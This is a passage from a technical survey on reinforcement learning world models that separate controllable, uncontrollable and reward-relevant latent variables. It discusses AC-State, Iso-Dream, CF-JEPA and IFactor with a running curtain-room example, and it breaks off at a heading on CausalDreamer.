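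Efroni and colleagues tested PPE on a simulated combination lock with ten actions. One sequence of actions earns a reward of 1 at the end and another earns 0.1, while a wrong action ruins the rest of the episode. The observations also contain random bits that change over time. They measured how many episodes each method needed to average at least half the best return, with a limit of 500,000 episodes and five runs per method.

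PPE succeeded at every length tested, from 5 to 40 steps. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed even at 5 steps, and a version with an exploration bonus succeeded only at 5 and 10. An agent with a one-step inverse model failed at every length. Its encoder had trouble separating two good states that have no common predecessor. A bisimulation agent also failed at every length, as expected when most episodes contain no reward.

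### A guarantee for the latent state

PPE needs to restart from nearly the same controllable state in every episode. Lamb and colleagues removed this requirement in AC-State, which learns from one continuous recording. Its encoder assigns each observation to one of a finite number of codes, and its loss is

$$-\ln q\big(a_t\mid f(o_t),f(o_{t+k}),k\big)$$

Training draws $k$ at random up to a maximum horizon. A bottleneck penalises information in the codes, because without the penalty an encoder could keep the whole image and predict the actions just as well.

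The argument for AC-State has two parts. The first shows that the best predictor doesn't need the exogenous part. Suppose the policy $\pi$ that gathers the data ignores it too. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the first action $a$, given observations with controllable states $s$ and $s'$ that are $k$ steps apart, is

$$P(a\mid o_t,o_{t+k},k)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,k)}{\sum_{\tilde a}\pi(\tilde a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,\tilde a,k)}$$

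The probability of the exogenous change is the same for every action, so it cancels.

The second part shows that no coarser grouping of observations fits all the predictions. Lamb and colleagues assume that the controllable part has finitely many states and changes deterministically, that the agent can get from any of these states to any other within $D$ steps, and that the data cover every state and action. They then show by induction on the horizon that any two controllable states differ in at least one prediction within $D$ steps.

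But the multi-step loss also fails on the original ring, where the agent cannot wait. Opposite positions are three steps apart, so at any given horizon the agent can reach only one of the two. The model receives the horizon as an input, so it can tell which of the two positions a shared code represents, and three codes are enough at every horizon. The guarantee can therefore hold only for systems without such strict alternation.

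The main experiment used a real robot arm that moved between nine positions in a grid, with walls between some of them. The area around the arm contained a television, flashing lights, a colour-changing lamp, drinking-bird toys and people moving about. Lamb and colleagues recorded 14,000 random movements over six hours. They trained a probe to predict the arm's position from each method's latent state, and measured how far the learned transitions were from the true ones.

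| Training objective | Position predicted correctly | Error in transitions |
|---|---|---|
| AC-State | 99.83% | 0.52% |
| One-step inverse model | 86.75% | 16.6% |
| Contrastive | 33.05% | 66.1% |
| Forward prediction of images | 21.30% | 76.4% |
| Reconstruction | 20.82% | 82.2% |

Both inverse models ignored the background, but the one-step model made the error that the theory predicts by merging the three positions in the middle row.

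In a second experiment, the agent had to explore a maze with 68 positions while eight other agents moved through mazes of their own. A third of its actions sent it back to the start. AC-State used its learned states to plan routes to rarely visited places and reached all 68 positions, while the other methods reached 20 to 25. But it needed somewhat more codes than positions. With a limit of 60 codes it explored 97.1% of the maze with an 8.7% transition error, and with 80 it explored all of it with no transition error. In practice, the bottleneck finds a small latent state but not necessarily the smallest.

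The conditions exclude many robotics problems. Lamb and colleagues note that requiring a finite state space rules out continuous control, and that the number of states becomes unmanageable when an arm has many joints or there are several objects. If a robot can break or get permanently stuck, the environment also violates the assumption that every state can be reached from every other.

### What the curtain room loses

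With random actions, the curtain room meets the conditions for AC-State. The action sets the curtain, so the controllable part has two states, open and closed. The weather and the plane change independently of the curtain. The agent can influence the bird by moving the curtain, but the bird depends only on the curtain's current position and chance, and it affects nothing afterwards, so it counts as random variation in how the room looks.

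The next curtain position already reveals the last action, and observations further ahead carry no information about it. AC-State therefore keeps only the curtain.

In version A this does no harm, because the optimal policy doesn't depend on the weather. In version B, a policy that reads only this latent state can earn at most 0.10 per step, compared with 0.25 for the optimal policy, because the latent state leaves out the weather.

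More data would not solve the problem. The two versions have the same images and dynamics and differ only in their rewards, so a method that never sees reward learns the same latent state for both. That state can't both exclude the weather as a distractor in version A and include it as the one useful variable in version B.

Data that break the conditions could cause the latent state to retain the weather. If the recorded agent opened the curtain only in sunshine, the current weather would reveal its action even when the second observation came several steps later, so the multi-step loss would favour keeping the weather. To keep exogenous variables out of the latent state, Lamb and colleagues require data from a policy that ignores them.

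Efroni and colleagues avoid this loss by using the controllable states only for exploration. If reward depends on the exogenous part, they pass PPE's paths to another algorithm, which learns a policy from the full observations. In version B, PPE would learn how to open and close the curtain, and the policy could still learn to respond to the weather.

### The general result

In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) prove that the problem extends beyond examples like this one. They call a representation sufficient if it merges two states only when every action has the same optimal value in both. This is stricter than requiring that the representation can express an optimal policy, because it also guarantees that Q-learning, a standard method that learns the values of actions, can find that policy. They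 call a training objective sufficient if every representation that maximises it is sufficient.

An encoder trained with inverse dynamics can discard information needed to choose the best action, even with ideal data and unlimited model capacity. In one counterexample, the encoder merges two states that need different actions, yet its output still allows perfect action prediction. The resulting policy earns half the best possible return. Training the encoder to predict the current reward as well doesn't help, because the two merged states can have the same current reward.

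The same thing can happen in version B. To predict reward, the latent state has to separate sun from cloud when the curtain is open. When the curtain is closed, reward is 0 in any weather, so the encoder can merge the two cases. A policy that reads only the current latent state can then earn about 0.19 per step by closing the curtain when it detects cloud and reopening it at random to check the weather. This is more than 0.10 but less than 0.25.

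Rakelly and colleagues also tested the result on a game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained encoders on 50,000 random transitions, froze them, and then trained agents on their latent states. The agent does not control the fruit, and the encoder with the inverse objective stored the fruit's position poorly. Agents that used this encoder learned more slowly and reached lower returns, and adding coloured circles to the background widened the gap. A self-driving car could have the same problem with a traffic light, because it cannot change the light's colour but needs to know it.

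Forward prediction does pass the test for every reward function. Its representations keep whatever helps predict the next latent state from the current one and the action, which includes the weather but also every predictable distractor. Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that no smaller representation would be sufficient for every policy. This is plausible because some reward function could make almost any predictable variable matter.

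### Iso-Dream: using what the agent cannot control

*Iso-Dream* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) separates the uncontrollable part of the scene but still gives it to the policy, because it can matter for choosing actions. A driver, for example, can't steer the other cars but watches them closely. The world model extends Dreamer with three branches. One predicts how controllable states $s_t$ respond to actions, one predicts uncontrollable states $z_t$ without receiving the actions, and one stores the static background. An inverse dynamics loss on the first branch encourages it to capture the effects of actions. As in TIA, masks combine the branches' images into one.

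Before each decision, Iso-Dream rolls the uncontrollable branch forward several steps. An attention mechanism compares the current controllable state with each predicted uncontrollable state, gives more weight to those that match it well, and adds their weighted average to the controllable state:

$$h_t=s_t+\mathrm{softmax}\big(s_t\,z_{t:t+\tau}^{\top}\big)\,z_{t:t+\tau}$$

Here $\tau$ is the number of steps the agent looks ahead, and the policy takes $h_t$ as input. The agent does this both in imagination and in the real environment. With the forecast, the policy doesn't have to learn the prediction itself, although the forecast contains no information about the future beyond what is already in the model's current state.

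In version B, such an agent could keep the weather in the uncontrollable branch and still earn 0.25 per step, but the designer has to decide beforehand whether the policy receives that branch. For tasks where the uncontrollable part is just noise, Pan and colleagues give the policy only $s_t$. The same choice in version B would again limit the agent to 0.10, provided that $s_t$ contained no information about the weather.

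The control suite tests use video backgrounds, so they mainly test the separation. Iso-Dream scored 911 on Walker Walk and 659 on Cheetah Run, compared with 655 and 475 for DreamerV2, but its lead on Finger Spin was small (800 to 755). On Hopper Stand it scored 746 to DreamerV2's 260, but both standard deviations were above 300, and all the results come from three seeds. Driving in CARLA tests forecasting better, because the other vehicles affect what the agent should do. Pan and colleagues report that Iso-Dream outperformed existing approaches by large margins there too.

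In the first version, the controllable branch sometimes captured all the movement in the scene, and the other branch learned almost nothing. The inverse loss did not prevent this, because predicting the action requires the controllable branch to contain the agent's movements but doesn't stop it from storing everything else.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Isolated Imaginations* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this in a second version, Iso-Dream++. During training, both branches receive a batch of hypothetical actions from the same state. The loss rewards the controllable branch for predicting different outcomes and penalises the other branch if its predictions vary with the action.

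Iso-Dream++ also lets the controllable branch occasionally influence the other one. If the agent's car moves into another lane, the cars behind it will usually slow down. An agent that assumed they never react might stay behind a slow vehicle rather than change lanes. When the model detects such an event, it uses the controllable state to predict the next step of the other branch, $p(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,s_t)$. It then lets that branch evolve on its own for the rest of the forecast.

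Strictly speaking, the other cars are then controllable, because the agent's position influences them. The second branch contains things that the agent doesn't move directly, and only some of them are exogenous. Pan and colleagues report that Iso-Dream++ significantly outperformed existing methods in both CARLA and the control suite.

### CF-JEPA: planning without rewards

*CF-JEPA*, from October 2026, plans with only the controllable part of the latent state. It is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a type of world model that predicts the next latent state without reconstructing the image. Such models can collapse, because the encoder can make prediction trivial by mapping every image to the same point.

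The latent state has 192 numbers, 128 in the controllable block and 64 in the uncontrollable one. Each block has its own transition model, and only the controllable one receives the action. Three further losses shape the blocks:

- An inverse dynamics loss trains the controllable block to reveal the action.
- An adversarial loss removes information about the action from the uncontrollable block.
- A regulariser called SIGReg spreads out the latent vectors to prevent collapse.

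The model trains on recorded images and actions without rewards. A user then supplies an image of the goal, and the planner uses the model to search for a sequence of five actions that brings the controllable block close to that of the goal image.

The experiments compared CF-JEPA with two similar models that do not divide their latent state. LeWM uses SIGReg to prevent collapse, while SMWM uses an inverse dynamics loss. The distractors were two coloured rectangles that moved along the edges of the image without blocking the view of the task. The table gives success rates. The clean-image results for LeWM and SMWM come from their original papers.

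| Task | LeWM, clean | SMWM, clean | CF-JEPA, clean | LeWM, distractors | SMWM, distractors | CF-JEPA, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (a jointed arm) | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| PushT (pushing a block) | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| OGBench Cube (moving a cube) | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| TwoRoom (navigation) | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

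With two rectangles, CF-JEPA had a clear advantage over SMWM only on Reacher. The gap widened on PushT and TwoRoom with more rectangles. With 64 rectangles on PushT, CF-JEPA succeeded in 57% of trials and SMWM in 27%. With 32 on TwoRoom, the rates were 82% and 46%. On a simulated robot task with 16 rectangles, CF-JEPA brought a cube to within 3 cm of its goal in 53% of trials, compared with 38% for SMWM.

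These comparisons do not show how much the partition contributed, because CF-JEPA combines SIGReg with an inverse dynamics loss, while each of the other models has only one of the two. A model with both losses and an undivided latent state would have been a more informative baseline.

Decoding the blocks separately on Reacher gives more direct evidence of what they contain. A decoder given only the controllable block reproduced the arm without the distractors, while one given the uncontrollable block produced only a blur where the arm should be.

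The fixed division can also cause leakage. On PushT, CF-JEPA did better when trained with distractors than without them, even on clean test images. The researchers suspect that SIGReg fills both blocks of the latent state even when the scene contains nothing uncontrollable, which pushes useful information into the wrong block. In support of this, probes of the controllable block recovered the pushed object's position and angle more accurately when the model had trained with distractors.

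The insufficiency result does not affect these tasks, because every goal is an arrangement of things the agent can move. It would matter if success depended on something outside the agent's control, such as an automatic door. *CF-JEPA* acknowledges that its method cannot handle an object that covers the task, and that it would need an extension for scenes where the uncontrollable part affects the controllable one, such as a person working next to a robot.

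### Separating individual controllable variables

All these methods put everything the agent controls in one block. *From Pixels to Factors* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris, 2025) tries to separate the variables inside it. Its method, Action-Controllable Factorization, relies on actions often changing only a few variables. The paper illustrates this with a lamp that has one switch for power and another for colour. Comparing the effect of pressing the power switch with that of doing nothing isolates the power variable, because the colour behaves the same way in both cases.

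The method makes this comparison with a ratio of probabilities, where $a_0$ is the action of doing nothing:

$$\log\frac{P(o'\mid o,a)}{P(o'\mid o,a_0)}$$

Variables that the action does not affect contribute equally to both probabilities, so they cancel in the ratio. Classifiers learn this ratio by distinguishing transitions that follow different actions. The latent state must also support predicting both the action and the next latent state.

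Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that this can recover each controllable variable up to relabelling. The proof requires, among other conditions, that every variable responds to some action in a way that differs from its natural behaviour, and that each action in the learned model changes the behaviour of at most one variable. In tests on three small games with image observations (Taxi, FourRooms and DoorKey), the method recovered the controllable variables more accurately than three other representation learning methods.

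The curtain room does not meet these conditions. Every action affects the curtain, and "open" also affects the bird, so no comparison isolates either of them. The proof also requires each variable to be affected by at least one action, which excludes the weather.

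## IFactor: when the four blocks can be recovered

Most of the methods so far give a world model a structure, train it and then inspect what each block holds. For Denoised MDPs, twelve splits of the curtain room fit the same data equally well, so we could not tell from the fit which split was right. *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with IFactor, a Dreamer-based agent with four blocks, and gives a theorem about when data determine those blocks.

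### Two models with the same fit

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if no two settings of its parameters produce the same distribution of data. For an example where this fails, suppose a camera shows a cup at position $x$ and a knife at position $y$. The two positions are independent, and each has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. One world model stores $x$ and $y$. Another stores

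$$u=\frac{x+y}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{x-y}{\sqrt2}$$

The variables $u$ and $v$ are also independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The second model's decoder can compute $x=(u+v)/\sqrt2$ and $y=(u-v)/\sqrt2$ and then draw the same picture. Each image therefore has the same probability under both models.

Watching the objects over time may not help either. If each position keeps a fraction $\rho$ of its previous value and adds independent noise of the same size, $u$ and $v$ follow the same rule. But the models still differ when they are used. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to slide a cup without moving a nearby knife. In the second model, raising $u$ by 1 moves both objects by 0.71.

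Statisticians have long known this problem from factor analysis, where the data are linear mixtures of hidden variables. The problem disappears there if the hidden variables are independent and not Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that nonlinear mixtures like camera images need further structure, such as dependence over time or an observed variable that changes the distribution of the hidden ones.

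In reinforcement learning, the action is such a variable. Suppose the action pushes the cup, so that $x'=\rho x+a+\text{noise}$, while the knife moves as before. Then $u$ and $v$ both shift by $0.71a$. The two pairs are no longer equally good, because a model that must predict one of its two variables without seeing the action will do worse with $u$ and $v$ than with $x$ and $y$.

DSReg distinguishes the cup and knife positions from $u$ and $v$ without using actions or rewards. The cup's position affects one set of pixels and the knife's affects another, but $u$ and $v$ each affect both sets. DSReg therefore searches for the rotation that leaves the fewest dependencies between latent variables and observed values. Zheng and colleagues prove that this recovers each variable up to order and sign if no two variables affect exactly the same observed values and no dependencies cancel out. However,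 DSReg doesn't identify which variables the agent controls or which affect reward.

### Four blocks and two tests

IFactor defines its blocks on a causal graph, in which an arrow means direct influence. A variable's block depends on whether an arrow leads to it from the last action and whether a chain of arrows leads from it to present or future reward. The examples come from Liu and colleagues and describe an agent that drives a car.

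| Block | Arrow from the last action | Path to reward | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s^{ar}$ | Yes | Yes | The car's speed, position and direction |
| $s^{\bar a r}$ | No | Yes | Surrounding vehicles, weather |
| $s^{a\bar r}$ | Yes | No | Music, air conditioning |
| $s^{\bar a\bar r}$ | No | No | Distant scenery |

The two reward-relevant blocks together are $s^r$, and the two blocks that receive an arrow from the action are $s^a$. Their complements are $s^{\bar r}$ and $s^{\bar a}$.

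Liu and colleagues call $s^a$ "controllable", but it contains only one-step controllable variables. Surrounding vehicles are in $s^{\bar a r}$ even though the agent can influence them through its own car, as in Iso-Dream++.

Each property has a statistical test. With $R_t$ for the discounted sum of rewards from step $t$ onwards, a variable $s_{i,t}$ belongs to

- $s^a$ if and only if it depends on $a_{t-1}$ once $s_{t-1}$ is known
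- $s^r$ if and only if it depends on $R_t$ once $a_{t-1}$, $a_t$ and $s^r_{t-1}$ are known

The second test is more selective than TIA's criterion, which keeps anything that correlates with reward out of the distractor block. Under the second test, a variable can correlate with reward and still count as irrelevant if the recent actions and the previous reward-relevant state explain the correlation.

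Both tests assume faithfulness, which means variables are independent in the data only when the graph implies it. The assumption can fail when one variable fully determines another.

### The world model and its objective

The transition model has one component for each block:

$$p(s^{ar}_t\mid s^r_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\quad p(s^{\bar a r}_t\mid s^r_{t-1}),\quad p(s^{a\bar r}_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\quad p(s^{\bar a\bar r}_t\mid s_{t-1})$$

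The reward-relevant blocks can influence each other from one step to the next. In a Denoised MDP, by contrast, $y$ can't influence $x$ or be influenced by it. The irrelevant blocks can respond to everything but can't affect the relevant ones, since any variable that did would have a path to reward. Within a single step, the four blocks must be independent given the previous state and action.

Training maximises Dreamer's objective with a separate KL weight for each block. The reward model reads only $s^r$, and so does the policy. Two further terms turn the tests into training signals:

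$$\lambda_1\big[I(R_t;\,s^r_t,a_{t-1:t},s^r_{t-1})-I(R_t;\,s^{\bar r}_t,a_{t-1:t},s^r_{t-1})\big]$$

$$\lambda_2\big[I(a_{t-1};\,s^a_t,s_{t-1})-I(a_{t-1};\,s^{\bar a}_t,s_{t-1})\big]$$

The first term rewards information about the return in $s^r$ and penalises it in $s^{\bar r}$. The second rewards information about the last action in $s^a$ and penalises it in $s^{\bar a}$. Each term is a difference of ordinary mutual informations, even though the tests are conditional. Each conditional mutual information equals an ordinary one minus a quantity, such as $I(R_t;a_{t-1:t},s^r_{t-1})$, that is the same in both halves of the difference and therefore cancels.

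Four small networks estimate the mutual informations. Each learns to give high scores to values that occurred together and low scores to values paired at random. Training alternates between improving these networks and updating the world model.

Liu and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero in most experiments. The model already feeds the action only to the transition components for $s^a$, and its reward model takes only $s^r$ as input. These restrictions were often enough. The weights were 0.1 in cart-pole, on the robot desk, and on Reacher with a video background and a shaking camera. On Reacher, removing the terms mixed the blocks and lowered returns considerably.

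### What the theorem requires

The theorem states that all four blocks are blockwise identifiable (recoverable up to an invertible relabelling inside each block) if the world has IFactor's causal structure and two assumptions hold. Both concern the function $f$ that produces the image and the return:

$$[o_t,R_t]=f(s^r_t,s^{\bar r}_t,\eta_t)$$

Here $\eta_t$ stands for everything else that affects the return, such as later chance events.

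The first assumption is that $f$ is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse. The current image and the future return together must therefore determine every latent variable. The return alone does not have to, since many states can have the same return.

This assumption fails when something relevant isn't visible, such as an object's speed or an object hidden behind another. IFactor's encoder can infer such things from earlier images, but the theorem is about the current image. In the curtain room, the assumption would fail if a closed curtain hid the weather from the camera.

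The second assumption concerns the Jacobian $J_f$, the matrix of derivatives that measures how strongly each output responds to each latent variable. If $n$ variables affect an output, there must be $n$ states at which that output's rows of the Jacobian are linearly independent. There must also be a single constant matrix that maps these rows to rows with the learned Jacobian's zero pattern at all of these states, and it must have the same zero entries as the actual mixing between true and learned variables.

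An example with two lamps of brightness $x_1$ and $x_2$ shows why the reward's derivatives must vary between states. If the reward depends only on $x_1+x_2$, its derivatives are $(1,1)$ in every state. When both lamps flicker in the same way, a model can store the total brightness as reward-relevant and the difference $x_1-x_2$ as irrelevant, and still predict every reward, even though each lamp affects reward. If the reward is instead $x_1+x_1x_2$, its derivatives are $(1+x_2,\,x_1)$, which equal $(1,0)$ when both lamps are off and $(1,1)$ when $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$. Because these two vectors are linearly independent, a model that leaves the difference out of the reward-relevant block can no longer predict every reward.

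Liu and colleagues note that a linear $f$ violates this assumption, because its Jacobian is constant. The assumption is likely to fail for simple rewards, since many tasks give a fixed reward per unit of progress. Binary variables such as those in the curtain room have no derivatives, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

The proof first recovers $s^a$ from the effect of actions, then $s^r$ from the structure of the return. Their shared part is $s^{ar}$, and the other three blocks follow. The first step uses only the fact that actions change the distribution of $s^a$ but not that of $s^{\bar a}$, which does not seem to be enough. In the cup and knife example, a model could store $x+y$ in the controllable block and $y$ in the other. The action would still affect only the controllable block, but that block would now contain information about the knife.

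IFactor's transition structure excludes this mixture if the knife moves partly at random, because each random movement would change both blocks in the same step. The structure requires the blocks to be independent given the previous state and action. If the knife's movement is fully predictable, this requirement doesn't exclude the mixture.

The proof also assumes that every combination of block values can occur. Physical objects often violate this, since a robot's arm and the object beside it can't occupy the same place. Liu and colleagues say their method's basic limitation is the assumption that latent variables don't influence each other within a single time step. This can fail if the camera records too few frames per second, because an arm can then reach an object and move it between two images.

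### Recovery on synthetic data

The first experiment used data that satisfied the theorem's conditions by design. Liu and colleagues generated 100,000 data points from a system with eight latent variables, two in each block, and five possible actions. A random three-layer neural network turned the latent variables into observations.

They then used a flexible form of regression to predict the true blocks from the learned ones, and the learned ones from the true ones. $R^2$, the share of variation that the prediction explains, was at least 0.97 for every block in both directions and at most 0.25 between blocks that should not match. Denoised MDP averaged only 0.34 in one direction and 0.37 in the other, but the blocks in these data influence one another, which its structure does not allow.

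Liu and colleagues ran this test without the two mutual information terms, so the theorem's conditions and the structure of the transition model were enough for training to find the blocks. The test can't show how often real tasks meet those conditions.

### Why the pole counts as uncontrollable

The next environment was a version of cart-pole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. Liu and colleagues added a second cart-pole that the agent can't affect, and a green light that it can brighten or dim without affecting reward. They changed each block's values one at a time and decoded the results into images to see what the block encoded.

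| Block | What changed in the image |
|---|---|
| $s^{ar}$ | Position of the cart |
| $s^{\bar a r}$ | Angle of the pole |
| $s^{a\bar r}$ | Brightness of the green light |
| $s^{\bar a\bar r}$ | The second cart-pole |

The model places the pole in the uncontrollable block, although the agent's task is to control it. Liu and colleagues explain that the force acts on the cart in the current step and influences the pole's angle only in the next one. The angle therefore has no arrow from the last action, so it meets their definition of uncontrollable.

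The label describes how quickly an action takes effect, not whether the agent can influence the pole. The agent affects the pole through the cart, so the pole is controllable by this report's definition.

The label also depends on the length of a time step. If each step lasted twice as long, the push would reach the pole within one step, and the angle would move to $s^{ar}$ with no change in the physics or the agent's behaviour. Even at the original step length, the assignment is debatable, because the force enters the accelerations of the cart and the pole at the same time in the standard cart-pole equations. The order in which the simulator updates positions and velocities then determines which variables receive an arrow from the action.

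The separation was also less clean than it looks in the decoded images. The true cart position explained 74% of the variation in the cart block, but the true pole angle explained 53%. For the pole block, the angle explained 80% and the cart position 55%. Some of this overlap may be real correlation, since the cart has to move when the pole leans, but some may be leakage. Standard cart-pole simulators contain no randomness once the action is known, so the pole's angle could enter the cart block in the same way as the predictable knife.

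When Liu and colleagues treated the two reward-relevant blocks as one, the scores rose to 0.93 and 0.97. So the model separated relevant from irrelevant variables better than it separated the cart from the pole. But the block for the second cart-pole explained 47% of the variation in the balanced pole's angle, which suggests that some relevant information leaked into it too.

### The robot desk and the control suite

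On the robot desk, IFactor performed about as well as Denoised MDP and better than the other agents in the comparison. Unexpectedly, it put the television's green hue, which the agent is rewarded for, in $s^{a\bar r}$, the block for things that don't affect reward.

Liu and colleagues argue that it is correct to class the hue as reward-irrelevant, because it adds no information about reward once the state of the arm and the button is known. But the hue is reward-relevant by the graph definition, since changing it directly would change the reward. The two criteria give different results because the button determines the hue, which violates faithfulness. "Reward-irrelevant" here means redundant for predicting the return.

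The IFactor paper also tests which blocks a policy needs by keeping the trained encoder fixed and training new policies with SAC on different combinations of blocks. The policy given both reward-relevant blocks, $s^r$, did best. Policies given only $s^{ar}$, only the irrelevant blocks, or $s^r$ together with irrelevant blocks did worse.

The policies with extra blocks had all the information in $s^r$, so their lower returns mean that the additional input made learning harder. The result for $s^{ar}$ alone shows that $s^{\bar a r}$ contained something useful. Liu and colleagues cite this as evidence that a policy needs uncontrollable variables, contrary to Denoised MDPs. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because $s^{\bar a r}$ can also include parts of the robot that respond to actions with a delay, so withholding the block may have removed information about the robot's arm. The experiment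 also tests what a newly trained policy can learn from each block, not what an existing policy responds to.

IFactor had the highest average return in eleven of twelve DeepMind Control Suite settings. In the twelfth, it tied with DreamerPro, an agent that doesn't reconstruct images. The table gives IFactor's return first and Denoised MDP's second.

| Variant | Cheetah Run | Walker Walk | Reacher Easy |
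|---|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 874 / 771 | 966 / 947 | 924 / 686 |
| Video background | 573 / 431 | 917 / 790 | 963 / 544 |
| Video and disturbed sensor | 456 / 400 | 701 / 661 | 839 / 561 |
| Video and shaking camera | 418 / 294 | 524 / 291 | 736 / 213 |

These 2023 results come from three runs per setting, and some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On Cheetah Run with video, for example, IFactor's standard deviation was 193. IFactor also led by 238 points on Reacher without distractors, so at least some of its advantage must come from something other than removing distractors.

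Decoded images from the control suite show the same labelling problem as cart-pole. The block $s^{ar}$ captured only part of the robot's movement, while the two reward-relevant blocks together captured it precisely. Part of a joint's position follows from its previous position and velocity, and IFactor classifies that part as uncontrollable.

### One variable per block in the curtain room

By IFactor's graph definitions, each variable in the curtain room gets its own block. The result is the same for versions A and B.

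| Block | Variable | Input to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| $s^{ar}$ | Curtain | Yes |
| $s^{\bar a r}$ | Weather | Yes |
| $s^{a\bar r}$ | Bird | No |
| $s^{\bar a\bar r}$ | Plane | No |

The policy therefore receives the curtain and the weather, the same information that bisimulation keeps, but in separate blocks. In version B this includes the one variable that the optimal policy depends on, so the agent can earn the full 0.25 per step. In version A the weather is a distractor, but the policy still receives it. Liu and colleagues describe $s^r$ as a minimal set of variables for learning a policy. Version A is a counterexample, because an agent could learn to open the curtain without information about the weather.

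IFactor doesn't have to keep the bird, as TIA did under random actions, because once the last action is known, the bird's presence is random and carries no information about reward.

The curtain itself fails the test for reward relevance because the last action fully determines its position, so the curtain adds no information once that action is known. This is the same failure of faithfulness as with the green hue. If the curtain occasionally jammed, its position would vary for a given action and it would pass the test. In training, the reward model should still keep the curtain in $s^r$, because it must predict the current reward from $s^r$ without the action as input.

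The bird's place is less certain in a trained model. As with Denoised MDPs, the model could store the random draw behind the bird's behaviour instead of the bird itself. The draw could then share a block with the plane and leave $s^{a\bar r}$ empty. An invertible mapping rules this out, because the draw can't be recovered from an image with a closed curtain. But the training objective doesn't enforce invertibility. In all their experiments, Liu and colleagues gave the two reward-irrelevant blocks equal KL weights, so the KL penalty is the same for storing the bird or the draw. Training could therefore end with either one stored, though the policy would receive neither as input.

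### How recovery depends on the data

The theorem describes what unlimited data can determine, but an agent collects data with its own policy, which might hardly vary its actions or might visit only a small part of the environment. Two papers from 2026 examine these cases for world models that learn without reconstructing images.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, study systems in which the next latent state is a linear function of the current one and the action, plus noise:

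$$z_{t+1}=Az_t+Ba_t+\text{noise}$$

If the policy always chooses $a_t=Kz_t$, then $z_{t+1}=(A+BK)z_t$ plus noise, and we can estimate only the sum $A+BK$ from the data. For example, if a single variable has $A=0.5$, $B=1$ and $K=0.3$, its next value is on average 0.8 times its current one. A model with $A=0.8$ and $B=0$ makes the same predictions on these data, although the action has no effect in that model.

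IFactor treats a variable as controllable if it depends on the action once the previous state is known. Under a deterministic policy that reads the state, the previous state already determines the action, so no variable can pass this test. In version B of the curtain room, the optimal policy opens the curtain exactly when the weather is sunny. In data from that policy, the current weather determines the next curtain position, so a model can predict the curtain without the action and could place it in $s^{\bar a r}$, the uncontrollable, reward-relevant block.

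Random exploration solves this in principle, but a little may not be enough. Zhang, Guan and colleagues consider a policy whose actions vary randomly with standard deviation $\sigma$ in any given state. They show that a model with a small extra error $\delta$ on the training data can have an error of $\delta/\sigma^2$ when actions vary with a standard deviation of 1. With $\sigma=0.1$, the error is a hundred times larger. This example doesn't bound the error in the worst case.

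Their experiments show the same trend with four kinds of nonlinear observation. Without random variation, models predicted the outcomes of the policy's own actions accurately but those of other actions badly. More variation improved these predictions and the plans that relied on them. The theory covers only linear dynamics with Gaussian latent states and invertible observations. But the ambiguity between $A$ and $B$ comes from the data, so a decoder wouldn't remove it.

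In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) study when an encoder recovers the latent variables. LeJEPA trains an encoder to give related observations, such as successive images, similar codes. It uses SIGReg, the regulariser in CF-JEPA, to keep the overall distribution of codes Gaussian. If the true latent variables are Gaussian and each keeps a fraction $\rho$ of its value from step to step, the best encoder recovers them up to a rotation.

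The proof compares how strongly different functions of the latent variables correlate between successive steps. A linear function has a correlation of $\rho$, a purely quadratic one $\rho^2$ and a purely cubic one $\rho^3$. With $\rho=0.9$, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, so any nonlinear distortion makes successive codes less similar. A rotation is linear and doesn't lower the correlation, so even perfect training of this kind wouldn't separate the blocks.

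Klindt and colleagues tested this on Reacher, whose arm has two joint angles. When they sampled the angles from a Gaussian process with $\rho=0.99$, $R^2$ was 0.95 both for predicting the learned codes from the angles and for predicting the angles from the codes. They then trained on 10,000 episodes from a reinforcement learning policy, trying seven different gaps between the paired images. The true angles never explained more than half of the variation in the codes. At the best gap, the codes still predicted the two angles with $R^2$ of 0.80 and 0.78, so much of the information was present in a distorted form. Plans that followed a straight line in this latent space took longer routes than plans made with the encoder trained on the Gaussian process samples.

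The policy's data violated several assumptions at once. The angles weren't Gaussian, one joint changed faster than the other, and the angles wrapped around at their limits. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the failure came from the policy pursuing a goal.

These scores don't apply to IFactor because, unlike LeJEPA, it has a decoder and uses actions and rewards. But its theorem also requires data from the whole range of latent states, and a policy that has learned its task tends to visit fewer of them. Klindt and colleagues recommend exploration that resembles a random walk in all directions. This is a compromise for IFactor, because a random walk may rarely reach a sparse reward, and without rewards in the data, IFactor can't distinguish $s^r$ from $s^{\bar r}$.

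## CausalDreamer: adding the partition to a pretrained video model

IFactor trains its encoder together with its transition and reward models, so actions and rewards can influence what the latent state stores. Developers of recent large world models usually train the encoder first, on video alone, and then freeze it. CausalDreamer tries to add IFactor's four blocks to such a model without retraining the encoder.

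### A tokenizer and a transformer

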